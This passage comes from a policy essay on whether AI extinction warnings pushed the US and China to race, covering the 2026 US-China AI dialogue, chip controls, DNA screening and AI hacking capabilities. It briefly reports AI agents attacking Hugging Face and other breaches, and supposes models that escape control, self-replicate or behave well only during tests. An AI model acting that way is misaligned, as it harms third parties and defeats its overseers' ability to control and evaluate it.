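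When Kuiken heard a question about whether anyone could control the machine, he responded by discussing which country should own it. This is how a government official might respond if warnings about AI's power encouraged governments to race. But the reasons he gave for the project were that everyone seemed to be heading towards AGI and that China might surprise the United States. He cited no warning about extinction.

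Some people who fear AI blamed themselves for encouraging the race. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter under *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI* wrote that "we contributed to this", because many important people had read Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay. The timing fits, since the essay appeared five months before the proposal. But Aschenbrenner was arguing for an American lead. If he influenced the commission, that shows that a call to race can encourage racing, which is much less surprising than a warning doing so.

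### The AI Action Plan and what companies asked for

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The resulting plan, released in July, compared the contest with China to the space race and promised great gains in wealth and military strength. It also called for research on controlling AI and for tests of whether powerful models threatened national security.

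Other parts of the government liked the nuclear comparison. Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* quotes a post in which the Department of Energy called AI "the next Manhattan Project" and promised an American victory. The columnist Thomas Friedman used the same comparison to argue that the United States and China should regulate AI together, as governments had once done with nuclear weapons. The 2023 extinction statement had also made the comparison, but readers can take the history of nuclear weapons as a reason either to race or to cooperate.

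Officials asked for public comments while drafting the plan. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, studied the AI companies' comments and found that the companies had thoroughly adopted the language of national security.

| Company | How it described the competition | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" | A voluntary partnership with the federal government and relief from state laws |
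| Google | A "global AI competition" that policy decisions will settle | A federal law that overrides state laws on the most advanced models |
| Anthropic | China's "efforts to build powerful dual-use AI systems" | Fewer barriers to rapid deployment, more energy, and the means for government to assess powerful models quickly |

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed the extinction statement less than two years earlier. But except for Anthropic's request about assessing models, the companies could have made all these requests even if AI were no more dangerous than a search engine. They wanted fewer rules and could argue for them persuasively by pointing to China.

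Technology companies had argued before that restricting them would help their Chinese competitors, even when no one was claiming that their products could cause human extinction. Abiri notes that Mark Zuckerberg's talking points for a 2018 Senate hearing included the claim that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

Amodei's Senate testimony in July 2023 is a better example of a warning combined with a race argument. He told senators that AI could pose "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security within two or three years, and that an American pause would give adversaries with different values power over AI. A senator who accepted both points would have had good reason to want careful American companies to hurry.

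### Abiri's answer to the race argument

Abiri calls the usual conclusion the "Regulation Sacrifice", meaning the belief that a country should give up safety rules to win the race and deal with the risks afterwards. He accepts for the sake of argument that national security comes first, and then asks whether giving up the rules would improve it. That requires three assumptions:

1. A country can turn a short burst of speed into a lasting lead.
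2. Safety rules slow companies down enough to matter.
3. The security gained by being first outweighs the new dangers of moving fast.

His best evidence is against the first assumption. In January 2024 the top American model was 9.3% ahead of the best Chinese one on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. By February 2025 the lead had shrunk to 1.7%. Over 2024 the gap on a general knowledge test fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3, and on a mathematics test from 24.3 to 1.6. American companies had about ten times as much computing power, and private investors put $109 billion into AI in the United States in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion in China.

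Some of this narrowing is misleading, because the best models were close to full marks on the knowledge test and had little room to pull ahead. But American politicians who favor racing also report that the American lead is shrinking. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) described Chinese models as close to the frontier and said that much of their apparent progress came from capabilities extracted from American models.

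A short lead does not necessarily favor regulation, because rules that delayed the United States by three months would erase a three-month lead. Abiri answers that such a short lead is not worth permanent risks. Aschenbrenner would disagree, since he expects a few months to be decisive once AI can improve itself.

Abiri's case against the second assumption is weaker. He relies on companies that say clear rules help them work and on research about pollution standards. He credits those standards with helping to create electric carmakers such as Tesla and BYD, but an audit of an AI model may not affect innovation in the same way. On the third assumption, he argues that racing without rules would leave a country more exposed to hacking and propaganda soon, to bioweapons later, and eventually to AI that nobody can control. A government that believed him would regulate to protect itself, which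 would also make other countries safer.

### Chinese documents on the same question

Chinese officials mostly give reasons other than American talk about AI's power for pursuing the technology. If that talk had pushed China into a race, they might be expected to refer to it. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in October 2018 that China should take the high ground in core AI technologies. In April 2025 he told it that China should master advanced chips and basic software, and he warned of AI's "unprecedented risks and challenges". The computer scientist Gao Wen wrote in the *People's Daily* in February 2025 that AI was a "strategic commanding height" in competition between major powers.

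Chinese officials have also presented their policy as a response to American pressure. At the UN Security Council in July 2023, Ambassador Zhang Jun accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony and obstructing others' development. The same month, Chinese regulators published final rules for chatbots and similar services, dropping a draft requirement for blanket licensing but keeping security assessments and strict content controls. Abiri sees this as a narrower Chinese version of the Regulation Sacrifice, though he admits that outsiders must infer motives because Chinese policy debates are secretive.

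None of these statements describes a crash programme to build AGI, and American analysts have since described a different strategy. In March 2026, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) explained how Chinese companies release open models and use AI throughout manufacturing, which produces industrial data for improving it further. The technology chapters of the commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) cover data and China's attempt to control each stage of AI production, from chips to finished models. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) also names AI, chips and data security as the focus of the report's 30 recommendations. The commission had earlier proposed a race to AGI, and it still treated China as a rival, but its concerns were now factories and data.

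Chinese readers notice these reports. In August 2026 the news site 观察者网 (Guancha), in *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), accused the commission of hype for claiming that China's data could give the country an advantage. The article gives no sign that American alarm had persuaded anyone in China to race harder, though one dismissive article is weak evidence of what officials think in private.

### Whether talk of catastrophe weakened safety standards

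Warnings could also do harm by changing how much risk people accept. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) make this argument about military AI in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. Both work at the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry. They begin with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped establish the study of technological risk.

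Starr proposed that nuclear power should expose each person to no more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year. He thought experts in a democracy should measure such risks and leave the public and its representatives to decide which were acceptable. He also distinguished risks to individuals from risks to society as a whole, and thought autocracies and armed forces gave too much weight to risks to society.

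According to Khlaaf and Myers West, talk of an arms race and of "existential" risk shifts attention to the survival of society, so harm to some soldiers or civilians seems minor compared with staying ahead of China. Without agreed limits, AI companies set their own, and they use terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" more loosely than safety engineers do. As a result, Khlaaf and Myers West argue, armed forces adopt unreliable systems that an enemy could exploit.

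The paper makes a persuasive case that the vocabulary has changed. It is harder to show that security language has lowered any actual threshold because, as the paper acknowledges, governments had never agreed on one for AI. The paper instead compares AI with the standards for older technologies.

By those older standards, the extinction warnings would be a strong argument for restraint. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than a 10% chance of extinction within a decade means a risk to each person of roughly 1% a year, about 100 times Starr's upper limit. Someone who accepted both figures would have to stop building such systems, unless they also assumed that a rival would build them anyway. The race argument therefore seems to raise the tolerated risk more than the fear of extinction does.

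*Apocalyptic imaginaries*, a study of how people talk about nuclear weapons and military AI, finds that they describe the same weapons both as a possible cause of catastrophe and as indispensable to a nation's survival. It concludes that shared ideas about how exceptional and controllable these weapons are have helped steer governments away from disarmament or bans and towards managing risks and limiting who has the weapons. For AI, that approach would favor keeping powerful systems from terrorists and smaller states while the great powers kept building them.

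Fear has sometimes led governments to limit weapons rather than race to build them. Tech Policy Press' *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* argues that fear of nuclear catastrophe helped win public support for arms control, and that pressure from scientists and others led to the Biological Weapons Convention. For years before those agreements, fear had also helped justify building the weapons, so it can have both effects in the same case.

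### What else caused the race

Governments had many reasons to compete over AI that did not depend on warnings of human extinction. The Chinese and American plans of 2017 to 2021 came before ChatGPT, whose success then showed investors how much money AI could make. Armed forces wanted AI for intelligence and weapons. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched one of OpenAI's best at the time. Schriver called the timing "really quite helpful" for those who wanted tighter export controls.

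Market share is another reason to race. The House Homeland Security Committee compares Chinese AI models to the cheap network equipment that Huawei and ZTE sold to small American telephone carriers, and that later cost billions of dollars to remove. The committee wants an American alternative that can compete on price. Both parties also support keeping America's lead, according to *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026), a report on a hearing that June. Even people who take the warnings seriously often accept this aim. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) argues that the companies' alarm should end the debate over whether government must act, but still asks how it can act "while maintaining America's lead".

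Officials citing the warnings as a reason to go faster would be evidence that the warnings added to all this. A few examples come close. In an article for Marine Corps University, Zweibelson argues that AGI may arrive within a decade and that the "Free World" must both win the race to it and avert the existential risks that any winner would face. He uses the danger to argue for racing, but he is proposing a philosophy of war, not setting policy.

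In May 2025 JD Vance told *The New York Times* that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI may escape human control. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* criticises the scenario as speculative science fiction, and quotes a passage in which people keep building more capable AI because they fear a catastrophic defeat by China. Asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. The interview shows that the warning failed to change his mind. It does not show that the warning made him want to race, because he had already played down safety in Paris that February.

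Trump's reaction in September 2026 is poor evidence that the warnings encouraged governments to race. He said his priority was to stay ahead of China (*Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction*, Business Standard, 2026) and called efforts to limit AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" (*Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, ABC News, 2026). On 19 September, 11 days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, he announced an "AI Force". But he blamed Democrats for the growing concern about AI and data centres (*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so he seems to have been answering opponents at home. He had also made AI dominance his policy 20 months earlier.

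Other comparisons also count against a strong version of the claim that the warnings encouraged governments to race. Britain was as exposed to the warnings in 2023 as any country and responded with a safety summit, although it had much less chance of winning a race than the United States or China. In the American texts that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded, "catastrophic" never appeared together with "militarization". If advocates of a military race had been borrowing from the extinction warnings, the two should have appeared together at least occasionally.

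The evidence that warnings about AI's power encouraged governments to race is only correlational. Warnings and government policies to compete in AI increased during the same years, partly because AI was improving.

There is better evidence that the warnings encouraged companies to race. Altman's 2015 email to Musk treated the danger as a reason for someone other than Google to develop AI first. In February 2023 Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent two decades warning about AI, had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but he was in a good position to know why OpenAI began.

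OpenAI then released ChatGPT, which did more than any warning to convince governments that AI was worth competing for. The warnings may therefore have contributed to the race mainly by inspiring people to found the companies, years before most officials paid attention to them. Those companies now exist, so a new warning would probably speed up the race less than one could have in 2010. It could still persuade leaders that AI is hard to control, which many do not yet accept.

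## What the United States and China have agreed and refused

American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the most powerful AI models, so a limit that both governments accepted would cover most of the danger. Sears's theory implies that the two governments will refuse such a limit while each sees the other mainly as a rival. Their direct talks are a better test of this prediction than the summits were, because each government had to persuade only the other.

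### The talks of 2024 and the scientists' warnings

American and Chinese officials held their first government meeting on AI risks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. They held no second round of these talks before President Joe Biden left office.

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already promised this publicly in 2022, so only China promised anything new. Neither country offered the other a way to check the promise, and checking would be very hard because inspectors would have to examine the software that nuclear commanders use.

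Scientists from the two countries agreed on much more. The International Dialogues on AI Safety began in England in October 2023, and their best-known participants include Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, a Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. In Beijing in March 2024, the group proposed red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval. In Venice that September, it warned that losing control of AI could be catastrophic "for all of humanity". It asked governments to prepare jointly for emergencies and to fund research on how countries could check each other's compliance. Geoffrey Hinton joined Yao and others at another meeting in Shanghai in July 2025.

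Rivalry evidently did not stop experts on both sides from describing the same danger in the same words. The Pugwash conferences are a Cold War precedent. American and Soviet scientists began meeting there in 1957 and discussed several ideas that later appeared in arms-control treaties. Those scientists mattered because some of them advised their governments. Yao may have similar access, since Xi wrote him a public letter of praise in June 2024, but outsiders can't tell how much his warnings influence Chinese policy.

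### The Washington summit of September 2026

President Donald Trump and Xi revived the government talks in Beijing in May 2026, despite tension between their governments. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had recently accused Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies. Four days after the visit, Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, announced that the two leaders had agreed on a dialogue between governments. In the remarks quoted in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), he spoke of developing and governing AI for the good of civilisation and did not mention any danger.

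The American agenda was more specific. Asia Times (2026) cites a July Reuters report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side, and that the two governments would discuss models that could change military power, attack critical infrastructure or disrupt labor markets. Bessent also ran the trade negotiations with China, so AI became part of the most active area of the relationship, but the officials responsible for it worked mainly on tariffs.

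Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own account of the results. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) contains the Chinese account. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) quotes and summarises the American one.

| | Chinese account | American account |
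|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | China-U.S. AI Dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits" |
| Next exchange | In November 2026 | By November 2026 |
| For emergencies | A communication channel for AI incidents | A communication channel for SI incidents |
| What to call the technology | No agreement mentioned | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" |

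The accounts describe the dialogue and the channel so similarly that the diplomats must have agreed on that wording together, but they give the dialogue different names. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the American name for the dialogue doesn't show that either government expects machines far more capable than people. His usage could also make things harder for campaigners, because people who hear a call to ban superintelligence may now think it means banning ChatGPT.

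AI was seventh of the eight items in the Chinese list. Neither government announced a limit on training, a common safety test or any form of inspection, and neither described a threat to humanity. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) points out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report through the channel and what each side would tell the other. Almost two months later, the governments had still not explained publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

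Kratsios set a limit on the talks, much as he had at the UN a year earlier. Stan quotes him as writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". An official who opposes international control on principle would presumably reject it even with an ally such as Canada. Because this objection doesn't depend on fear of China, the American refusal is weaker evidence for Sears's theory than it first appears.

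### What came of the November round

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release. He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Preventing misunderstandings would matter a great deal if governments ever adopted the strategy of deterrence by sabotage, because a mistaken alarm could then lead to an attack.

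Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November. The only passage on AI in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) is Xi's call for the two countries to coordinate against its safety risks and keep it under human control. Bessent went further the next day, saying on American television that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, which "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

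The Chinese account does not mention this agreement. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work. Bessent described it inconsistently, referring first to "any military decisions" and then only to major ones. A drone that chooses its own target would break the broader rule but perhaps not the narrower one. Under either rule, an officer with five seconds to approve a computer's recommendation could count as a human taking part.

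If Bessent described the agreement accurately, it extends the Lima understanding from nuclear weapons to other large military operations. That would be useful, but it would do little about the danger most extinction warnings describe, that people lose control of a system while developing it. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026, for example, involved no military decision that a human could have overruled.

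It is unclear whether the promised November round took place as a separate meeting. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, but neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's interview mentions a session of experts or an exchange of testing methods. The main announced result is an oral agreement that only one government has described.

On the same day, Trump and Xi met Vladimir Putin, the leader of the third of Sears's great powers. The three leaders reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they did not mention AI, according to the text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). They set no date for the nuclear dialogue, and Putin said that nobody would have to comply with the declaration, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

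### Human control and winning

Xi and Trump describe AI differently in public. At the Washington summit, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to manage AI for good and to keep its development "always under human control". Earlier that month, Trump had told reporters in Ireland, "Whoever wins with AI wins." ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes both men.

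Trump's language has shifted slightly. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Reuters reports that in November he said he and Xi had agreed that having guardrails was good. He did not say which guardrails, and an American company would find it hard to identify anything it had to do differently as a result.

Xi's language sounds closer to the extinction warnings, but the Chinese government had already used the phrase about human control in October 2023. The repetition suggests a settled position rather than a response to the incidents of 2026. AI safety researchers use "human control" to mean that people can correct or shut down a system that resists them. Chinese officials may also use it to mean that chatbots say nothing the Communist Party would object to, which Chinese regulations have required since 2023.

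In securitization theory, Trump's remark is a brief example of national securitization, with victory over a rival as the goal. Xi's is closer to a risk-based framing, since he describes a condition to maintain and asks for no emergency measures. But he was speaking to a foreign audience, and his speeches to the Politburo have also stressed mastering the core technologies.

### China's proposals for governing AI

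China has proposed more plans for global AI governance than the United States has. Xi announced the first, the Global AI Governance Initiative, on 18 October 2023, one day after Washington tightened its chip controls. It describes AI governance as bearing on "the future of humanity" and calls on countries to test systems according to their level of risk. It also opposes forming exclusive groups of countries and blocking others' access to the technology, an obvious reference to the chip controls.

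In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with its headquarters probably in Shanghai. The action plan that China published at the same time covers safety along with data, energy, open-source software and help for poorer countries. In 2024 the United States and China had co-sponsored each other's non-binding United Nations resolutions on AI. The American resolution, in March, was on safe and trustworthy AI, and the Chinese one, in July, was on help for poorer countries.

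None of these diplomatic texts presents AI as a threat to human survival. A Chinese standards committee came closer in September 2024, when it published a technical safety framework that included, among many other risks, the possibility that a future AI system might acquire resources, copy itself and try to take control from people. This passage resembles the warnings of Western organisations concerned about extinction, but the committee's proposed remedies were standards, monitoring and research.

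Chinese leaders have also argued that safety helps progress. At Davos in January 2025, Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier, compared AI to a car whose driver won't dare to accelerate on a motorway without reliable brakes. Three weeks later in Paris, JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". The Chinese government would probably find it easier than the American government to explain a safety agreement to its own officials.

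A sceptic can reply that these proposals serve China's interests. They would weaken the case for export controls and give Beijing more influence among developing countries, without making any Chinese company stop training a model. China can also propose a global institution at little risk while it expects the United States to refuse. Nobody will know how much access China would give foreign inspectors to its data centres until an American government asks for it.

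### Chips and the size of the lead

The two governments compete most directly over chips. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022. Some Chinese companies got around this by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. The US Commerce Department issued a rule on 16 November 2026 to stop them. According to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026), the rule requires licences for certain exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and limits how much data-centre capacity companies with headquarters in China may use.

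The rule may slow Chinese AI development. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said that Moonshot, a leading Chinese AI developer, expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost remote access entirely. In early December, Congress was considering even stricter controls in its annual defence bill.

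Trump still allows China to buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, under licence. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of them because China was trying to build its own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind".

Chinese models are much closer to American ones. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best downloadable Chinese model was about three months behind the best publicly available American ones. If the gap is that small, the six-week delay that Anthropic announced in November would use up about half of it. An American government that wants to stay ahead will therefore see even a modest pause as a serious setback unless China pauses too.

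A small gap gives China a reason to keep going too, since it can hope to catch up. But the gap also strengthens Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman's case for restraint, because neither government can be confident of winning decisively.

Chip controls also affect whether an agreement could work. Inspectors enforcing a limit on training need to know where the chips are, and American export licences provide records for some of them. But the controls encourage China to make its own chips, which Washington can't track through export licences, so over time they could remove one of the easiest ways to check compliance with a treaty.

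### Two readings of the talks

#### An early form of arms control

Some commentators have compared the incident channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, which also came from a modest agreement between enemies. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the US government needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments agreed to set up the hotline, a direct teleprinter link, in June 1963. Less than seven weeks later, they signed a treaty with Britain that banned most nuclear tests.

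A 1971 agreement is an even closer parallel. The United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other at once about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon, and the following year they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. On this reading, governments learn to cooperate on small matters that protect both of them (positive linkage) and then move on to larger ones. Fudan University's analysis of the May summit (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing similarly said that the Washington summit's emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability more durable.

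The talks have also continued through serious disputes. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms-control talks with the United States over American weapons sales to Taiwan. In November 2026 it did not cancel the leaders' meeting over the new chip rule, which Washington had issued only three days earlier.

#### Talks that cost neither side anything

The hotline did not stop the arms race, however, and the Soviet arsenal grew roughly tenfold between 1963 and the mid-1980s. The first hotline also came after a crisis that had frightened both leaders, and nothing comparable has yet happened with AI.

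China's record with such channels is discouraging. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the American defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined the call. An AI channel needs more goodwill than a military hotline. Both governments can usually detect a missile test, but the company concerned may be the only one that knows a model has escaped its controls. It would have to tell its own government, which would have to admit the failure to its main rival. If the system spread within hours, they would have little time to do this.

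Both governments also have reasons unrelated to safety for holding talks. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from the Washington research organisation CSIS, argued after the May summit that Beijing wanted to gain time and avoid new tariffs and export controls. Trump wanted agreements he could present as achievements. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe, but that their belief in AI's competitive value makes strong joint action very difficult.

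The content of the agreements so far better supports the sceptics, because neither government has accepted a limit that the other can check or given up anything it clearly wanted. The direction of events better supports the more hopeful reading. The two governments held a single unproductive meeting on AI in 2024, and their presidents now discuss the subject regularly. But two years of slightly better talks are weak evidence of a trend, particularly when the talks depend on the personal relationship between Trump and Xi.

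The talks, like the Bletchley Declaration, are evidence against the simplest version of Sears's theory, which holds that rivals cannot even agree that they share a danger. But they are consistent with his prediction that rivals will refuse to make binding commitments.

### Steps that would tell the readings apart

The governments' likely next steps include naming the officials who will answer the channel, defining an incident and exchanging test messages. These steps would be useful, but the governments would probably take them whether or not they intended to go further, so observers would learn very little from them.

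If the United States or China told the other within a day that one of its own AI models had escaped, it would be accepting embarrassment to warn of a shared danger. One such alert would make the channel between them more credible than several more declarations would.

Letting foreign experts test models would also require American companies to give up more than Chinese ones. Anyone can already download and examine many of the best Chinese models, but the leading American models are closed and their owners worry about theft. China could match the American concession by opening something it keeps closed, such as the records of how a company trained its most powerful system.

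A trial of verification would be the strongest evidence for the arms-control reading. Each country might let the other's inspectors visit one large data centre, or install devices there that record how the chips are used without revealing the model. Officials who expected the talks to lead nowhere would have little reason to take that risk. The trial would also give the two countries a way to check compliance with a limit, which could be narrow at first, such as a rule that no company may let AI improve its own successor without human approval at each stage.

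Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. If the truce collapses and the AI talks stop as soon as the tariffs return, the talks were probably part of the trade negotiations all along.

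## Whether bioweapon and cyberattack warnings help or displace the extinction warning

Governments have done more about the narrower dangers of AI than about extinction. Since early 2025, British and American officials have focused their AI institutes on the risks of weapons and crime, tightened controls on synthetic DNA and reportedly got leading companies to stop one line of research. People who fear extinction could see this as a first step or as a distraction.

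### Why officials accept narrower threats

A bioweapon attack or cyberattack usually has a human culprit. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* (February 2025), Kyle described state-sponsored hackers who write malicious code with AI, and fraudsters who stole $25 million by imitating bank officials on a video call. Police forces and spy agencies already pursue such people, but they have no experience with an AI system that causes harm nobody intended.

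Existing agencies also handle these threats. Kyle could assign work to Britain's defence laboratory, its cyber security centre and its interior ministry, but no ministry had a long-standing duty to keep AI under human control. Most countries also already outlaw making biological weapons and breaking into computers.

Officials can also measure the danger. Kyle reported that AI models had reached doctoral level on sets of chemistry and biology questions, and that his institute had found ways around the safeguards of every model it tested. Researchers also test whether models deceive people or resist oversight, but a good result is harder to trust because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.

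Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells add that rival governments each have a reason to stop AI from giving private groups the means of mass killing, because every state wants to keep its monopoly on the use of force. This shared motive makes positive linkage more likely than it would be for a weapon that only states could build.

### New names for two institutes

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit. On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the institute's concerns. It announced a new team on criminal misuse and ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. It did not mention losing control of AI.

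Britain had not dropped that subject, although anyone who read only the press release might think so. In his speech the same day, Kyle said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and that people must avoid it "at all costs". Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves". In July the institute announced a £15 million fund for alignment research.

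The change displaced the work on bias. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that specialists objected. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* interpreted the partnership with the defence laboratory as a turn towards using AI in defence, and warned that the models' weaknesses could endanger national security.

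The American change went further. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. The center would concentrate on "demonstrable" risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and would assess foreign AI systems. The announcement had no passage like Kyle's about losing control. The focus on demonstrable risks also works against the extinction warning, because nobody can demonstrate an extinction in advance.

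The British and American governments made similar name changes, with different consequences. Britain used security to justify work on dangers that included loss of control, while the American government narrowed its official list of dangers.

### Gene-synthesis screening

Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order. To screen an order, a seller checks whether it contains sequences from a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want them. The White House's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) called screening an "effective, targeted measure" against the misuse of biotechnology that relies on AI. As ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains, to get federal money for the life sciences, researchers had to buy from sellers who followed the framework.

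The screening framework came from Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. But in May 2025 Trump told agencies to revise or replace the framework, and the White House issued a stricter one on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline he had set.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the new rules, which take full effect in October 2027:

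- Federally funded researchers may buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, who must verify their customers and report suspicious orders.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology will test the screening software itself instead of relying on suppliers' assurances.
- Machines that make DNA inside a laboratory must refuse any job that the software has not approved, with limited exceptions for offline use.
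- Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

Companies and laboratories that take no federal money are exempt. Bipartisan bills would extend screening to them, but Congress has not passed one.

Nucleic acid synthesis screening survived the change of president that ended Biden's reporting duty for AI companies. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes its momentum to biosecurity incidents, agreement between the parties on national security, and support from an industry that wants clear rules. Screening also places no burden on AI companies, so the heads of the major ones gave up nothing by endorsing a June 2026 letter, reprinted by HEAL Security, in favor of making it mandatory. Their support shows that they take the biological danger seriously, but not that they would accept limits on themselves.

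Hopkins expects screening to spread abroad without a treaty if foreign suppliers have to follow American rules to sell in the United States. Other countries would then be safer because of a measure Washington took to protect itself.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic did not release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, publicly because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the company had shown at the launch that the model could find and exploit software flaws on its own. Anthropic sells AI and has an interest in making its models sound powerful, so its account is weak evidence of how far the model had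 advanced.

The restriction was short. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. OpenAI took a similar approach in September, planning to release its Astra model widely but limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Both companies delayed some customers' access without committing to stop building stronger models.

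Meanwhile, public warnings became more urgent. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned of attacks using advanced AI and said "The timeline is not years, it is months", as quoted in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had a similarly short time to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

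These warnings led to a different remedy from the extinction warning. The companies called for stronger defences, and the Five Eyes statement urged executives to use AI to build them. This gives people who believe the cyber warning a reason to buy more powerful models, which those who believe the extinction warning may want companies to stop making. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that the August letter followed several breaches by AI models themselves, including the attack on Hugging Face, and that these breaches had renewed calls to curb the technology. The letter's signatories, however, predicted attacks by people using AI.

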